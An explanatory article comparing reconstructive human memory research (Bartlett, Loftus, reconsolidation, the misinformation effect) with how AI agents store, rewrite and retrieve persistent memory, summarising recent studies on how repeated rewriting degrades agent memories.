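# Reconstructive memory and the reliability of persistent memory in AI agents

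## What is reconstructive memory, and how does an AI agent remember?

Reconstructive memory is the process of rebuilding an event from stored fragments, general knowledge and later information. The term comes from psychology, where it contrasts with the older, more intuitive view that the mind records an event once and plays it back on demand. AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and use software tools to carry out tasks, now keep memories too, mostly as text. In many designs, a language model writes this text, merges it with older text and condenses it when it grows too long. Such a memory is partly a recording and partly a reconstruction, in proportions that vary by product.

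### Recording and reconstruction in people

According to the reconstructive view of memory, people rebuild an experience when they recall it, so a memory can gain details as well as lose them, whereas a recording can only lose them. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett drew this view from experiments in which people retold an unfamiliar folk tale. On this view, no single place in the brain holds a complete copy of an experience. The sights, words and meanings of an episode leave separate traces, which the person joins together at recall. Where a piece is missing, the person fills the gap with a likely one from general knowledge. Psychologists call an organised body of such knowledge a schema. For example, someone recalling a restaurant dinner from last year may remember the bill arriving, even with no trace of that moment, because that is how restaurant dinners end. Such guesses are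 usually right, but when one is wrong, the person may not realise they guessed.

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval. Encoding turns an experience into something the brain can keep, and people encode what they took an event to mean along with what they saw and heard. Storage holds the memory over time, while consolidation makes it less dependent on the hippocampus, the structure that first binds the features of an episode together. During retrieval, a cue such as a question prompts the person to rebuild an account of the experience. A cue that fits several similar episodes tends to bring back what they have in common and miss the details that distinguish one of them.

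Memories can also be divided into episodic memories, which concern particular events, and semantic memories, which concern facts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, credits this distinction to the psychologist Endel Tulving's 1972 work. Remembering Monday's phone call about a delivery is episodic, while knowing that the delivery comes on Thursday is semantic. An episodic memory includes a speaker, a time and a setting, but a semantic memory can lack them. Most people know the capital of France but could not name the person who told them. Not knowing the source hardly matters there, but it matters a good deal for a delivery date that one person half remembered. Psychologists call the effort to work out where a memory came from source monitoring.

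### Where an agent keeps what it knows

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which normally don't change while an agent works. Information about the current task is in the context window, the text the model can read at one time, and is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. Ding and colleagues describe the usual agent as one that takes a task, reasons, calls tools, answers, and resets. They call an agent "always-on" only if its behaviour depends on what earlier sessions left behind, whether or not the software runs continuously.

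*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, separates memory inside the model's own architecture, such as its parameters and the internal states it computes while reading, from memory held outside it in conversation logs, user profiles, tool outputs and databases. Persistent memory is text or data that an agent stores outside its weights and reads in later steps or sessions. A memory record is one stored item, such as a fact, a note or a summary.

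Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the memory step of an agent's loop as an equation:

mₜ₊₁ = L(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The new memory is a function, L, of the old memory, the action the agent has just taken and what it observed afterwards. If L appends a line to a log, the old memory stays in the new one word for word. If L is a language model instructed to write an updated summary, the model processes every old sentence again at each step and may reword or drop any of them.

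Working systems mix the two. In *extraction*, a model reads a stretch of conversation and writes a few short facts. In *merging*, a model combines a new fact with older records on the same subject into one record that replaces them. In *compaction*, a model summarizes everything so far when the context window is nearly full, and the agent carries on from the summary.

In *retrieval by similarity*, an embedding model converts each record and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The software ranks the records by, for example, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and each record's vector m, (q · m) / (|q| |m|), and copies the top few into the context window. Answering from passages retrieved this way is called retrieval-augmented generation. The embedding model is itself a neural network, often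 one built from a language model. Because it outputs numbers rather than text, it can lead the software to retrieve the wrong record but can't change what a record says.

| Step | What produces the result | Can the wording change? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a chat log or tool output | Software copies text | No |
| Extracting facts from a conversation | A language model writes | Yes |
| Merging records | Usually a language model writes; in some designs software overwrites a field | Yes, and the old value may vanish |
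| Ranking records by similarity | An embedding model gives scores | No |
| Loading records into the context window | Software copies text, unless a model condenses it first | Only if a model condenses it |
| Compaction | A language model writes | Yes |
| Answering | A language model writes | Yes |

Software can copy an agent's memory word for word and still leave some of it out. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a session, whichever limit comes first. Loading can also involve more than copying. Google's Gemini models work with collections of mail and photos far larger than any context window, and *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a technique called "context packing" that selects pieces of personal information and synthesises them for the model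 to read.

### Write, update, retrieve, answer

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, a study of where memory errors begin, set out these operations as four stages. In slightly simplified notation:

- **Write**: w = W(x). The system turns a turn of conversation x into a new record w.
- **Update**: M′ = U(M, w). It adds w to the memory M, merging it into an existing record when both describe the same thing.
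- **Retrieve**: C = R(q, M). For a question q, it selects a set of records C.
- **Answer**: a = A(q, C). A model produces the answer a from the question and the selected records.

In the system that Jiang and colleagues built, every stage except the scoring of records during retrieval calls the same model. Each record has a version history that starts with the text first written from the conversation and gains a version at each merge. This history allows a precise definition of error, in which a stage is faulty for a given question if its input states a fact that the question needs and its output does not. The source of a wrong answer is the earliest faulty stage. The definition depends on the question because a summary that drops a speaker's name is harmless until someone asks who spoke.

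The write step corresponds roughly to encoding in people, and the update step to part of what happens during storage. The match is poorest at retrieval. When a person retrieves a memory, finding the fragments is hard to separate from building an account out of them. In an agent, software first fetches records verbatim, and then a model composes something from them. An engineer can therefore print C and read it before any rebuilding starts, which is impossible with a human witness. Unlike a person, an agent can also go back to a log of the original event if its designers chose to keep one.

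### Designs in use in late 2026

The simplest design is a verbatim store, in which the agent keeps an unedited log of what was said, done and observed, and searches it when needed. Claude's consumer app includes one. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search over past chats that uses retrieval-augmented generation and links its citations to the original conversations.

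A second family of systems stores extracted facts. It includes Mem0 and LangMem, two open-source libraries that developers add to their own agents. Much of what these systems keep depends on the instructions they give the model that extracts the facts. The prompt in *PSD* (2026), a research system, limits the model to five memories per conversation segment, with three or four preferred, and rules out trying to cover everything. Designs also differ in how they handle a fact that changes. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) contrasts retrieval stores with structured fact stores, which overwrite the old value, and with summaries that a model rewrites after every episode. Retrieval stores keep old entries when new ones are added, so one search can return both the old and new values.

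Other agents keep notes and edit them. Claude Code writes plain text files about the user's role and preferences, the corrections it has received, the state of the project and where to find outside information, and it rereads and revises them as it works. The software stamps a standard note file with the time of writing, and users can open, change or delete any file. People write separate instruction files. After compaction, the software rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, word for word, but an instruction given only in conversation may be lost. Anthropic sells a similar system to developers, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says the system uses files because agents do best with memory that builds on tools they already use.

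Memory can also be rewritten periodically, which Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both call "dreaming". Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next. A later pass can revise that decision. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews sessions and memory stores and curates the memories. According to Anthropic's technical guide, *Dreams*, one run takes an existing store and 1 to 100 session transcripts and produces a new store, in which a model has merged duplicates and replaced stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The run leaves the old store untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

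ChatGPT has moved furthest in this direction. Its first memory feature, in April 2024, was a list of saved notes, which the model wrote mostly when given a strong cue such as "remember that". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, announces a system that instead synthesizes memories in the background from many conversations. In OpenAI's example, the system records that a user is going to Singapore in July, then revises the record after the trip to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. Users see a summary page, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes it as a high-level view that may omit things the system can draw on. Some accounts can still use the old list.

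Claude's app has made the opposite change in timing. Its older version, which some enterprise customers still have, rewrote a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours. The current one saves individual topics during the conversation, so that, in Anthropic's example, a moved deadline is already in memory when the next chat begins. Gemini relies more on retrieval, fetching from mail, photos and earlier chats when the user asks a question. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* also describes a list of facts that users type in or ask Gemini to keep. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Google began rolling out a memory summary in November 2026, which users can read, correct and delete from. All three products combine access to original conversations with some form of condensed memory.

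### One remark through four stages

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an agent on Monday 2 November 2026, "I think the supplier moved delivery to Thursday." The chat log holds the sentence, the manager's name and the time. From these, the agent can conclude only that the manager believes, without being sure, that the supplier moved delivery to 5 November. The agent's store also contains an older record, "Delivery is on Tuesday."

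At the write stage, a model extracts the fact "Supplier may have moved delivery to Thursday." The record omits the speaker, so nothing in it distinguishes the manager's impression from an email sent by the supplier. It also omits the date, so "Thursday" no longer refers to a particular week. Extraction prompts can encourage this omission. The one in *PSD* lists metadata, such as the date of the conversation, among the things not to turn into memories, so the date is lost unless the software adds its own time stamp. The record is still hedged, but "I think" has become "may have", which doesn't show whose doubt it is.

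At the update stage, a model finds that the new record and the Tuesday record concern the same delivery, and merges them into "Delivery is on Thursday." This removes the hedge "I think" and any sign that the date had changed. A model can do this without malfunctioning. The compression prompt in *MemFolder* (2026), a system for managing agent memory, tells the model to drop low-priority details when space is tight, including modifiers, reasons and superseded states. A model could easily treat "I think" as a modifier, and Tuesday is a superseded state. Other instructions would have preserved other details. The merge prompt in the same system tells the model to resolve relative dates from time stamps, which would have turned "Thursday" into 5 November if the time stamp had still been available.

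Retrieval happens two weeks later, on Monday 16 November, when a colleague asks the agent when the delivery is due. The record is short and closely matches the question, so it ranks first. The software copies it into the context window unchanged, so nothing is lost at this stage. The original sentence may still be in the chat log, but this agent searches only its extracted facts.

The model answers, "Delivery is on Thursday," which accurately reports the only evidence the model has. The colleague takes it to mean 19 November and books a crew to unload the truck. By Jiang and colleagues' definition, the write stage caused the error about which Thursday, and the update stage caused the error about how sure anyone was, though both errors show up only in the answer. The answer then goes into the chat log with a new time stamp, and the next write can extract it as a second statement that delivery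 is on Thursday.

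## What happens to a memory that is rewritten many times?

The delivery record went wrong after two rewrites. An agent that works for months can rewrite one record hundreds of times, usually starting from the previous version. Psychologists have studied a human version of this process since 1932, when Bartlett published his experiments in *Remembering*. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

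### Bartlett's experiments

Bartlett's best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One of the young men goes. During the fight he hears the others say that he has been hit, though he feels nothing, and he decides that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett chose the tale because his English readers would find these events and the links between them strange.

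In *repeated reproduction*, one person read the story, wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, and wrote it down again after longer delays, sometimes years. In *serial reproduction*, one person's version became the text the next person read and recalled, as in the game of telephone. Under both methods the story became shorter and more English. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. People often left out the ghosts, and they supplied reasons for events that the story had left unexplained.

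Bartlett explained these changes with the idea of a schema. In his account, a schema shapes how a person takes in something new and changes as a result. He disliked the word because he found it both too definite and too sketchy. Later theorists gave the idea more precise forms, such as scripts and story grammars. According to *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023), there is now ample support for the view that people store stories in abstracted form and that schemas guide recall.

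His methods were informal. The delays depended largely on when he next met a participant, and he published sample retellings with commentary instead of scores and statistics. Several psychologists later attempted partial replications, failed, and concluded that the original results might not be repeatable. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure more closely. Their participants recalled the same story after 15 minutes and after a week, and those the researchers could reach recalled it again after six months. People forgot more as time passed, and distortions made up a growing proportion of what they recalled. At long delays they also added statements that had no basis in the story.

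Recall can also improve with repetition. In some experiments with poems and pictures, people remembered more on later tests than on earlier ones. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, attributed the difference from Bartlett's results mainly to the time between tests. Recall tends to improve over short intervals and decline over long ones. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points to several examples of detailed and accurate recall in Bartlett's own work, so his results do not show that memory is always unreliable.

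For agents, the difference between Bartlett's two methods matters most. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared them using lists of related words that leave out an obvious one, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" without "sleep". People who recalled a list repeatedly remembered about as many of the studied words each time, but the number fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. The missing word came up at about the same rate throughout, so it made up a growing share of what people in the chain recalled.

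Someone retelling a story still has traces of the original in memory, which is how a forgotten line of a poem can come back on the second attempt. When people pass a story along a chain, each listener has only the previous person's version. A model that rewrites a summary is in the same position as those listeners, even if it wrote the previous version itself, because its weights hold no trace of the conversation. If a rewrite drops a detail, the agent cannot recover it unless it also keeps a log and consults it.

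Chains also add material of their own. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) describes a statistical account in which each person combines what they heard with what they already expected, following Bayes' rule, and passes on the result. A simplified case with numbers shows the effect. If each person gives weight w to the number they heard and weight 1 − w to an expected value μ that everyone shares, then after n retellings the average is

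xₙ = wⁿx₀ + (1 − wⁿ)μ

where x₀ is the original number. With w = 0.9, the original has a weight of only 12% after 20 retellings. The chain ends up close to what its members expected before they heard anything.

### Does recalling a memory change it?

Bartlett's results show that errors grow from one retelling to the next, but they do not show that recall causes them. According to the theory of *reconsolidation*, recall could cause errors because it makes a memory temporarily unstable, and the brain has to store it again.

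Karim Nader and colleagues revived the idea in 2000 with an experiment on rats. They taught the animals to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the tone again, then injected the amygdala, a brain region central to fear, with a drug that blocks the protein production lasting memories need. These rats later showed much less fear of the tone, while rats that received the drug without first hearing the tone again stayed afraid. *Postretrieval Relearning Strengthens Hippocampal Memories via Destabilization and Reconsolidation* (Tay, Flavell and colleagues) found that the same process can also strengthen a memory when more fear training follows the reminder.

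The evidence in people is much weaker. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry *Dissociable stages of human memory consolidation and reconsolidation* lists a 2016 attempt by Hardwicke and colleagues to repeat a prominent human study. Their four direct and three conceptual replications found no reconsolidation effects in people's recall of learned sequences. The entry *Updating of episodic memories depends on the strength of new learning* lists another failed replication, from 2017, in which new learning after a reminder did not clearly differ from new learning alone.

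*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* reports a third failure, with fear memories and the drug propranolol. Its control groups also behaved unexpectedly, so the result is hard to interpret. In *Reminder-dependent alterations in long-term declarative memory expression*, Tay, Bolt and colleagues acknowledge that rival explanations and inconsistent replications have raised doubts about reconsolidation, especially in human memory for facts and events.

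People therefore don't necessarily rewrite a memory every time they recall it. An agent's stored record changes only if the agent writes something back.

### How losses compound

Suppose that each rewrite keeps any given detail with probability p, independently of other details and earlier rewrites. After n rewrites, the expected share of details left is pⁿ. A process that looks 95% accurate in a test of one rewrite would lose almost two-thirds of the details after 20 rewrites, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. With p = 0.99, the same loss would take about 100 rewrites.

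Real rewrites do not keep losing details at the rate this curve predicts. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story containing 26 details and asked it to pass the important parts on to the next agent. They ran 100 separate chains of 100 steps each. After 20 steps, about nine details remained, close to the 9.3 the formula gives for p = 0.95. By step 100, the formula predicts that probably none would remain, but the chains still held 8.8 on average.

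The main reason is that some details last much longer than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, and amounts of money and quantities had half-lives of more than 100 steps, but hedged phrases had a half-life of one step. Fragile details disappear early, leaving a text of about 50 words that the model can pass on almost intact. The prompt contributed to this by asking only for the important parts. When Ghafouri and Ferrara finally had the model rewrite the story for a human reader, the number of details went from 8.7 to 8.8, with no sign of the recovery that people can show on a second test.

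The formula also assumes that each detail is lost independently, but in practice details are lost together. If a model drops a paragraph, it loses every detail in it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using documents such as accounting ledgers and music notation from 52 professional fields. They had 19 models make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting a ledger by expense category and then merging it again. If a model made no errors, the final document would match the original.

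After one such round trip, GPT 5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the originals. After ten, they scored 71.5%. If every round trip had lost the same proportion as the first, the score would have fallen to 56%. Round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more caused about 80% of the total loss, but 45% of GPT 5.4's runs had no drop that large, so the average doesn't reliably predict what will happen to any one document. A short test doesn't reliably predict performance on a long task either. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. In runs of 50 round trips, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7%.

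### Errors that feed the next rewrite

Errors in one rewrite are also treated as fact in the next, so rewrites are not independent. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) described Bartlett-style chains of 50 steps, in which language models followed instructions such as rephrasing or continuing a text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used small models to translate English texts into another language and back 100 times.

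One news item, repeatedly translated into Thai and back, originally reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had wrecked a £50,000 car. By the tenth round trip, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number stayed the same, but its currency and what it referred to changed. The rate of loss depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama 3.1's factual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.018 per round trip through Thai and 0.004 through French.

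Those models are now well out of date, and their rates of loss are a poor guide to those of current models, but current models still distort content. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models of early 2026 mostly corrupted it. Users are probably less likely to notice corruption, because a wrong value leaves no gap.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "summarization drift" for what happens when an agent repeatedly condenses its history. The history becomes generic, and the agent then fails on unusual cases. But consolidation is meant to remove some detail. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls through text. A lesson about using a desk lamp gained support from several kinds of object, and later versions no longer listed them. A record of one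 errand with a remote control kept its destination at first, then shrank to an entry in a list of finished tasks, and then disappeared. Losing details of particular episodes while keeping the general method is useful as long as the method stays correct.

### Useful lessons that become faulty

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeated revision affects the lessons that agents write from their experience. In the main experiments, that experience consisted of problems the agent had already solved or that came with correct solutions, so bad experience could not explain a bad lesson.

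The tests included simulated housework, science experiments, online shopping and a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI Stream. In each puzzle, the model sees examples of coloured grids before and after a change and writes a program that makes the same change. The researchers built each puzzle by combining one of six rules for selecting shapes with one of seven for altering them, such as "take the largest shape and recolour it", so they knew exactly which puzzles belonged together.

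In the *static* condition, a model read all the solved problems and wrote its lessons in one pass, either for all the problems together or separately for each type. In the *streaming* condition, it received the problems in small batches and updated its lessons after each batch, as an agent at work would.

Streamed lessons often helped at first. On the science tasks, scores peaked near step 20 and then declined through step 100, in some cases to below the score without memory. In the shopping simulation, one method scored 0.64 with lessons drawn from 8 examples and 0.20 with lessons from 128, no better than without memory.

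One test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. It solved 18 of them with lessons from a single pass, but when it updated its lessons after every puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round, even though it had the correct solutions at each update.

This gap was smaller over ten repetitions. On the same 19 puzzles, the model averaged 70.0% with lessons from a single pass and 55.8% with streamed lessons. Some of the fall from 100% probably comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They used puzzles the model had already solved, but a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time, so the starting score of 100% overstates how reliably it could solve them.

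Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on a wider set of 33 puzzles, each of which it could solve at least half the time without memory. It averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten. The drop between the first pass and the tenth is the best evidence here, because the model used lessons in both cases and the choice of puzzles can't explain it. Without memory, the model solved every puzzle at least once in ten runs, but with the lessons from the tenth pass it never solved 13 of them.

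Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, lowered scores by less than four points, so the prompt's length does not explain the decline. Automatically tuning the prompt recovered part of the loss, raising one set of scores from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt included instructions to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

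### Keeping the episodes

The same experience was much more useful before a model turned it into lessons. On new puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% with no memory, 43.2% with lessons after 400 forced updates, and 76.6% with the original solved examples in its context window. In the household simulation, GPT-5.4-mini scored 51.6% without memory, 75.3% with the best of three lesson-writing methods, and 91.1% with separate logs of past attempts. Lessons scored higher than logs in a few cases. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with a lesson-writing method called ACE and 70% with the best set of logs.

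Another experiment let the model manage its own memory store. At each step it could *retain* a solved example, *delete* an entry, or *consolidate* examples into a lesson. One version forced the model to consolidate every time and kept no examples between rounds. A second let it choose among all three actions, and a third allowed only retaining and deleting.

When the model had the choice, it stored mostly examples and wrote few lessons, and over 400 steps it generally solved more puzzles than under forced consolidation. But a version with no lessons did as well or better, and a version with lessons but no examples was only as accurate as having no memory, so nearly all the benefit came from the examples. Free choice was not reliably better than forced consolidation. In the ten-run comparison, it scored 49.0% against 43.2% with one puzzle per update, but 39.8% against 47.8% with eight.

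### How the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms. One is *misgrouping*, in which the model combines experiences that have no common structure. Under forced consolidation, the model often merged puzzles that followed different selection rules. The version with free choice eventually collected examples of all six types, which shows that the model could separate them, but this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles, more time than forced consolidation allowed.

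Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In the household tasks, putting an object somewhere and cleaning it first are similar chores, and lessons from one interfered with the other. In the shopping simulation, one lesson led the agent to click "Next" in a loop when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Deleting only that lesson raised the success rate. On a sequence of 15 science tasks, a store that accumulated lessons from every task gathered overgeneralised entries at about five times the rate of stores that started empty for each task.

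The third mechanism, *overfitting*, occurs when experience is too narrow. After repeated updates on one type of puzzle, the model still did well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described features of the puzzles it had seen rather than the strategy for solving them.

To find out which part of an update causes the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could do. With one puzzle per update, the model scored 43.2% with ordinary rewriting, 50.0% when it could add lessons but not edit old ones, and 64.0% when it could also delete lessons. It scored 70.0% when it added lessons without seeing the old ones, still below the 76.6% it scored with the original examples.

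Stopping rewriting in place gained about 7 points, and then hiding the old lessons from the model gained another 20. This suggests that showing the model its old lessons does more damage than rewriting them in place, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging step. A likely explanation is that one early mistake influences every lesson the model writes after reading it, which the formula pⁿ leaves out. Hiding old lessons is not a practical fix, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. With eight puzzles per update, hiding them brought no clear benefit, and the store eventually outgrew the context window.

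Making fewer, larger updates is more practical. Under forced consolidation, accuracy at the end of the stream rose from 43.2% with one puzzle per update to 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update. Anthropic's "dreaming" process also works in large batches, but each run starts from an existing memory store, so repeated runs can still form a chain of rewrites.

### Do stronger models remove the decline?

Zhang and colleagues also let OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, freely inspect, revise and delete entries in the memory. They tested it on 50 puzzles with four models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

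| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. The strongest, GPT-5.5, peaked earliest and finished ten points below its score without memory, so greater ability did not delay the decline here. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its starting score, so its memory was still useful. Each puzzle counts for two points, and a model's peak score is partly luck because it is the highest of several, so the falls of 10 and 12 points are weaker evidence of decline than the two falls of 22.

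Other results are more favourable to strong models. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published memory systems on app and shopping tasks, and in 12 of 14 comparisons scores fell less from their peak with Claude Sonnet 5 than with GPT-5.4-mini. On the app tasks, ACE lost 10 points with Sonnet 5 and 50 with GPT-5.4-mini, but Mem0 lost 20 with Sonnet 5 and only 6 with GPT-5.4-mini. In the document experiments of Laban and colleagues, the final score was 14.7% for GPT 4o and 71.5% for GPT 5.4. The stronger models had large failures later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

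The design of the memory can matter more than the model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions and measured the share of facts missing from memory at the end. When models managed their own notes, newer models lost far less than older ones. GPT-6-luna lost 9% of facts compared with 76% for GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 1% compared with 17% for Haiku 4.5. In a system that repeatedly consolidated its whole memory, GPT-6-luna lost 97% and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. Systems that stored the raw history lost nothing, though they often answered with outdated values.

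Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model repairs only the stages it performs, and that memories with a tight size limit lose facts under every model they tested. A better model cannot fully overcome such a limit, because facts keep accumulating in a fixed space. Where there is enough space, a better model can preserve more details in each rewrite. By the simple formula, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the share of details that survive 100 rewrites from 37% to 90%. Details would still be lost, but many tasks would finish before the loss mattered.

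## What happens when plausible false details enter memory?

Rewriting alone can damage an accurate record, but people and agents also take in false details from outside sources, such as leading questions, other witnesses or web pages. Psychologists call the resulting loss of accuracy in memory of an event the misinformation effect. They have run hundreds of experiments on it since the 1970s but still disagree about its cause.

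### Questions that change the answer

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" with another verb for some students. The average estimate was 31.8 mph with "contacted", 34.0 with "hit" and 40.8 with "smashed". The true speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimates were 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two 40 mph crashes.

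The verb might have swayed people who were unsure between two speeds without changing their memory of the crash. To test whether memory changed too, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of a crash. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, though the film contained none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who had heard no speed question. People who had given higher speeds were more likely to report glass, but this explained only part of the difference. Among people with similar estimates, "smashed" still raised the share who reported glass by about 12 percentage points. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what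 people see and what they hear afterwards merge over time into one memory.

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) tested whether misinformation can displace a detail people had seen. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and the rest saw a yield sign. One item in a questionnaire then asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign. In the other version, the item said "yield sign" instead. After a 20-minute reading task, the students chose between two nearly identical slides, one with each sign. They chose correctly 75% of the time if the questionnaire had named the sign they had seen and 41% if it had named the other sign.

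The timing of the misleading question also mattered. In a larger experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues held the final test up to a week after the slides. When the misleading question came straight after the slides, 46% of students chose the right sign, compared with only 31.5% when it came just before the test, perhaps because a faded memory is easier to alter. Students who had read the misleading question a week before the test scored close to chance, as if they had forgotten both signs.

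### What happened to the stop sign?

One explanation of these results is that "yield sign" overwrites "stop sign" and the original memory is lost. Another is that both memories remain, but the newer one blocks or outcompetes the older one at recall. Sceptics say memory may not have changed at all. People who never noticed the sign would repeat the only one mentioned to them, and people who did notice it might trust the questionnaire more than their own memory.

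The score of 41% doesn't settle which account is correct. If the question had only erased the students' memory of the sign, they would have guessed and scored about 50%. Some of them must therefore have used what the question told them, which is consistent with all the accounts.

Loftus and colleagues found some evidence against guessing and deference as explanations. They had 90 people draw the scene from memory just after the slides, and 45% included the correct sign, which means many had noticed it. In another experiment, they explained the study's purpose at the end, then asked participants which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide, only two could report both correctly. Loftus and colleagues still left open whether the original memory had changed or still existed but the false one was recalled instead,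 since nobody can prove that a missing memory will never come back.

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test could not show damage to memory, and they devised a modified one. Suppose the slides show a can of Coke and a later text calls it 7-Up. The standard test offers Coke or 7-Up, while the modified test replaces 7-Up with Sunkist, a drink that appeared in neither the slides nor the text. People who missed the can, or who trust the text over their own memory, can no longer answer "7-Up", so guessing and deference can't lower the misled group's score. But if the text has erased some people's memory of the Coke, they have to guess, and the group's score falls.

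Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people in 100 remember the Coke. Without misinformation, the other 60 guess and half of them are right, for a total of 70 correct answers. With misinformation, 30 of those 60 remember reading "7-Up" and choose it, while the other 30 guess. The score on the standard test drops to 55, although nobody's memory of the Coke has changed. The score on the modified test is still 70. But if the text had erased that memory in half of the 40 people, the modified test would give 20 correct memories and 40 correct guesses, a total of 60.

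McCloskey and Zaragoza found that misled people did about as well as everyone else on the modified test. They concluded that there was no evidence that misinformation impairs memory of the original event.

Some later experiments did find that misled people scored lower on the modified test, more often after long delays, although the experiments with longer delays also differed in other ways. In others, misled people were as accurate as the rest but slower, whichever option they picked, which suggests that the false detail was still interfering. The modified test can also miss cases where both memories exist but one blocks the other. If the memory of "7-Up" blocks the memory of Coke only when 7-Up is among the choices, the test can't detect the block because it leaves 7-Up out. People who notice that misinformation contradicts what they saw, and who remember noticing, sometimes recognise the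 original detail better than people who were given no misinformation.

A meta-analysis of 25 studies, co-written by the psychologist Hartmut Blank, found that warning people about misinformation after they had encountered it cut its effect to less than half, on average. A warning cannot restore an erased memory, so much of the original information had probably survived. This inference is weaker for two-choice tests, where a warned person can reject the suggested answer without remembering the right one.

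The most direct recent test is *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the traffic-sign experiment online with a crash video made in the game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled people again did worse. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the test offered four answers and people bet points on their confidence, so deference explains only part of it. When Wiechert and colleagues showed the misleading version before the true one, the effect vanished. They read this as support for overwriting or blocking, and as evidence against the idea that people choose the false detail because it is more active in memory. But they warn that the change of order could itself explain the result.

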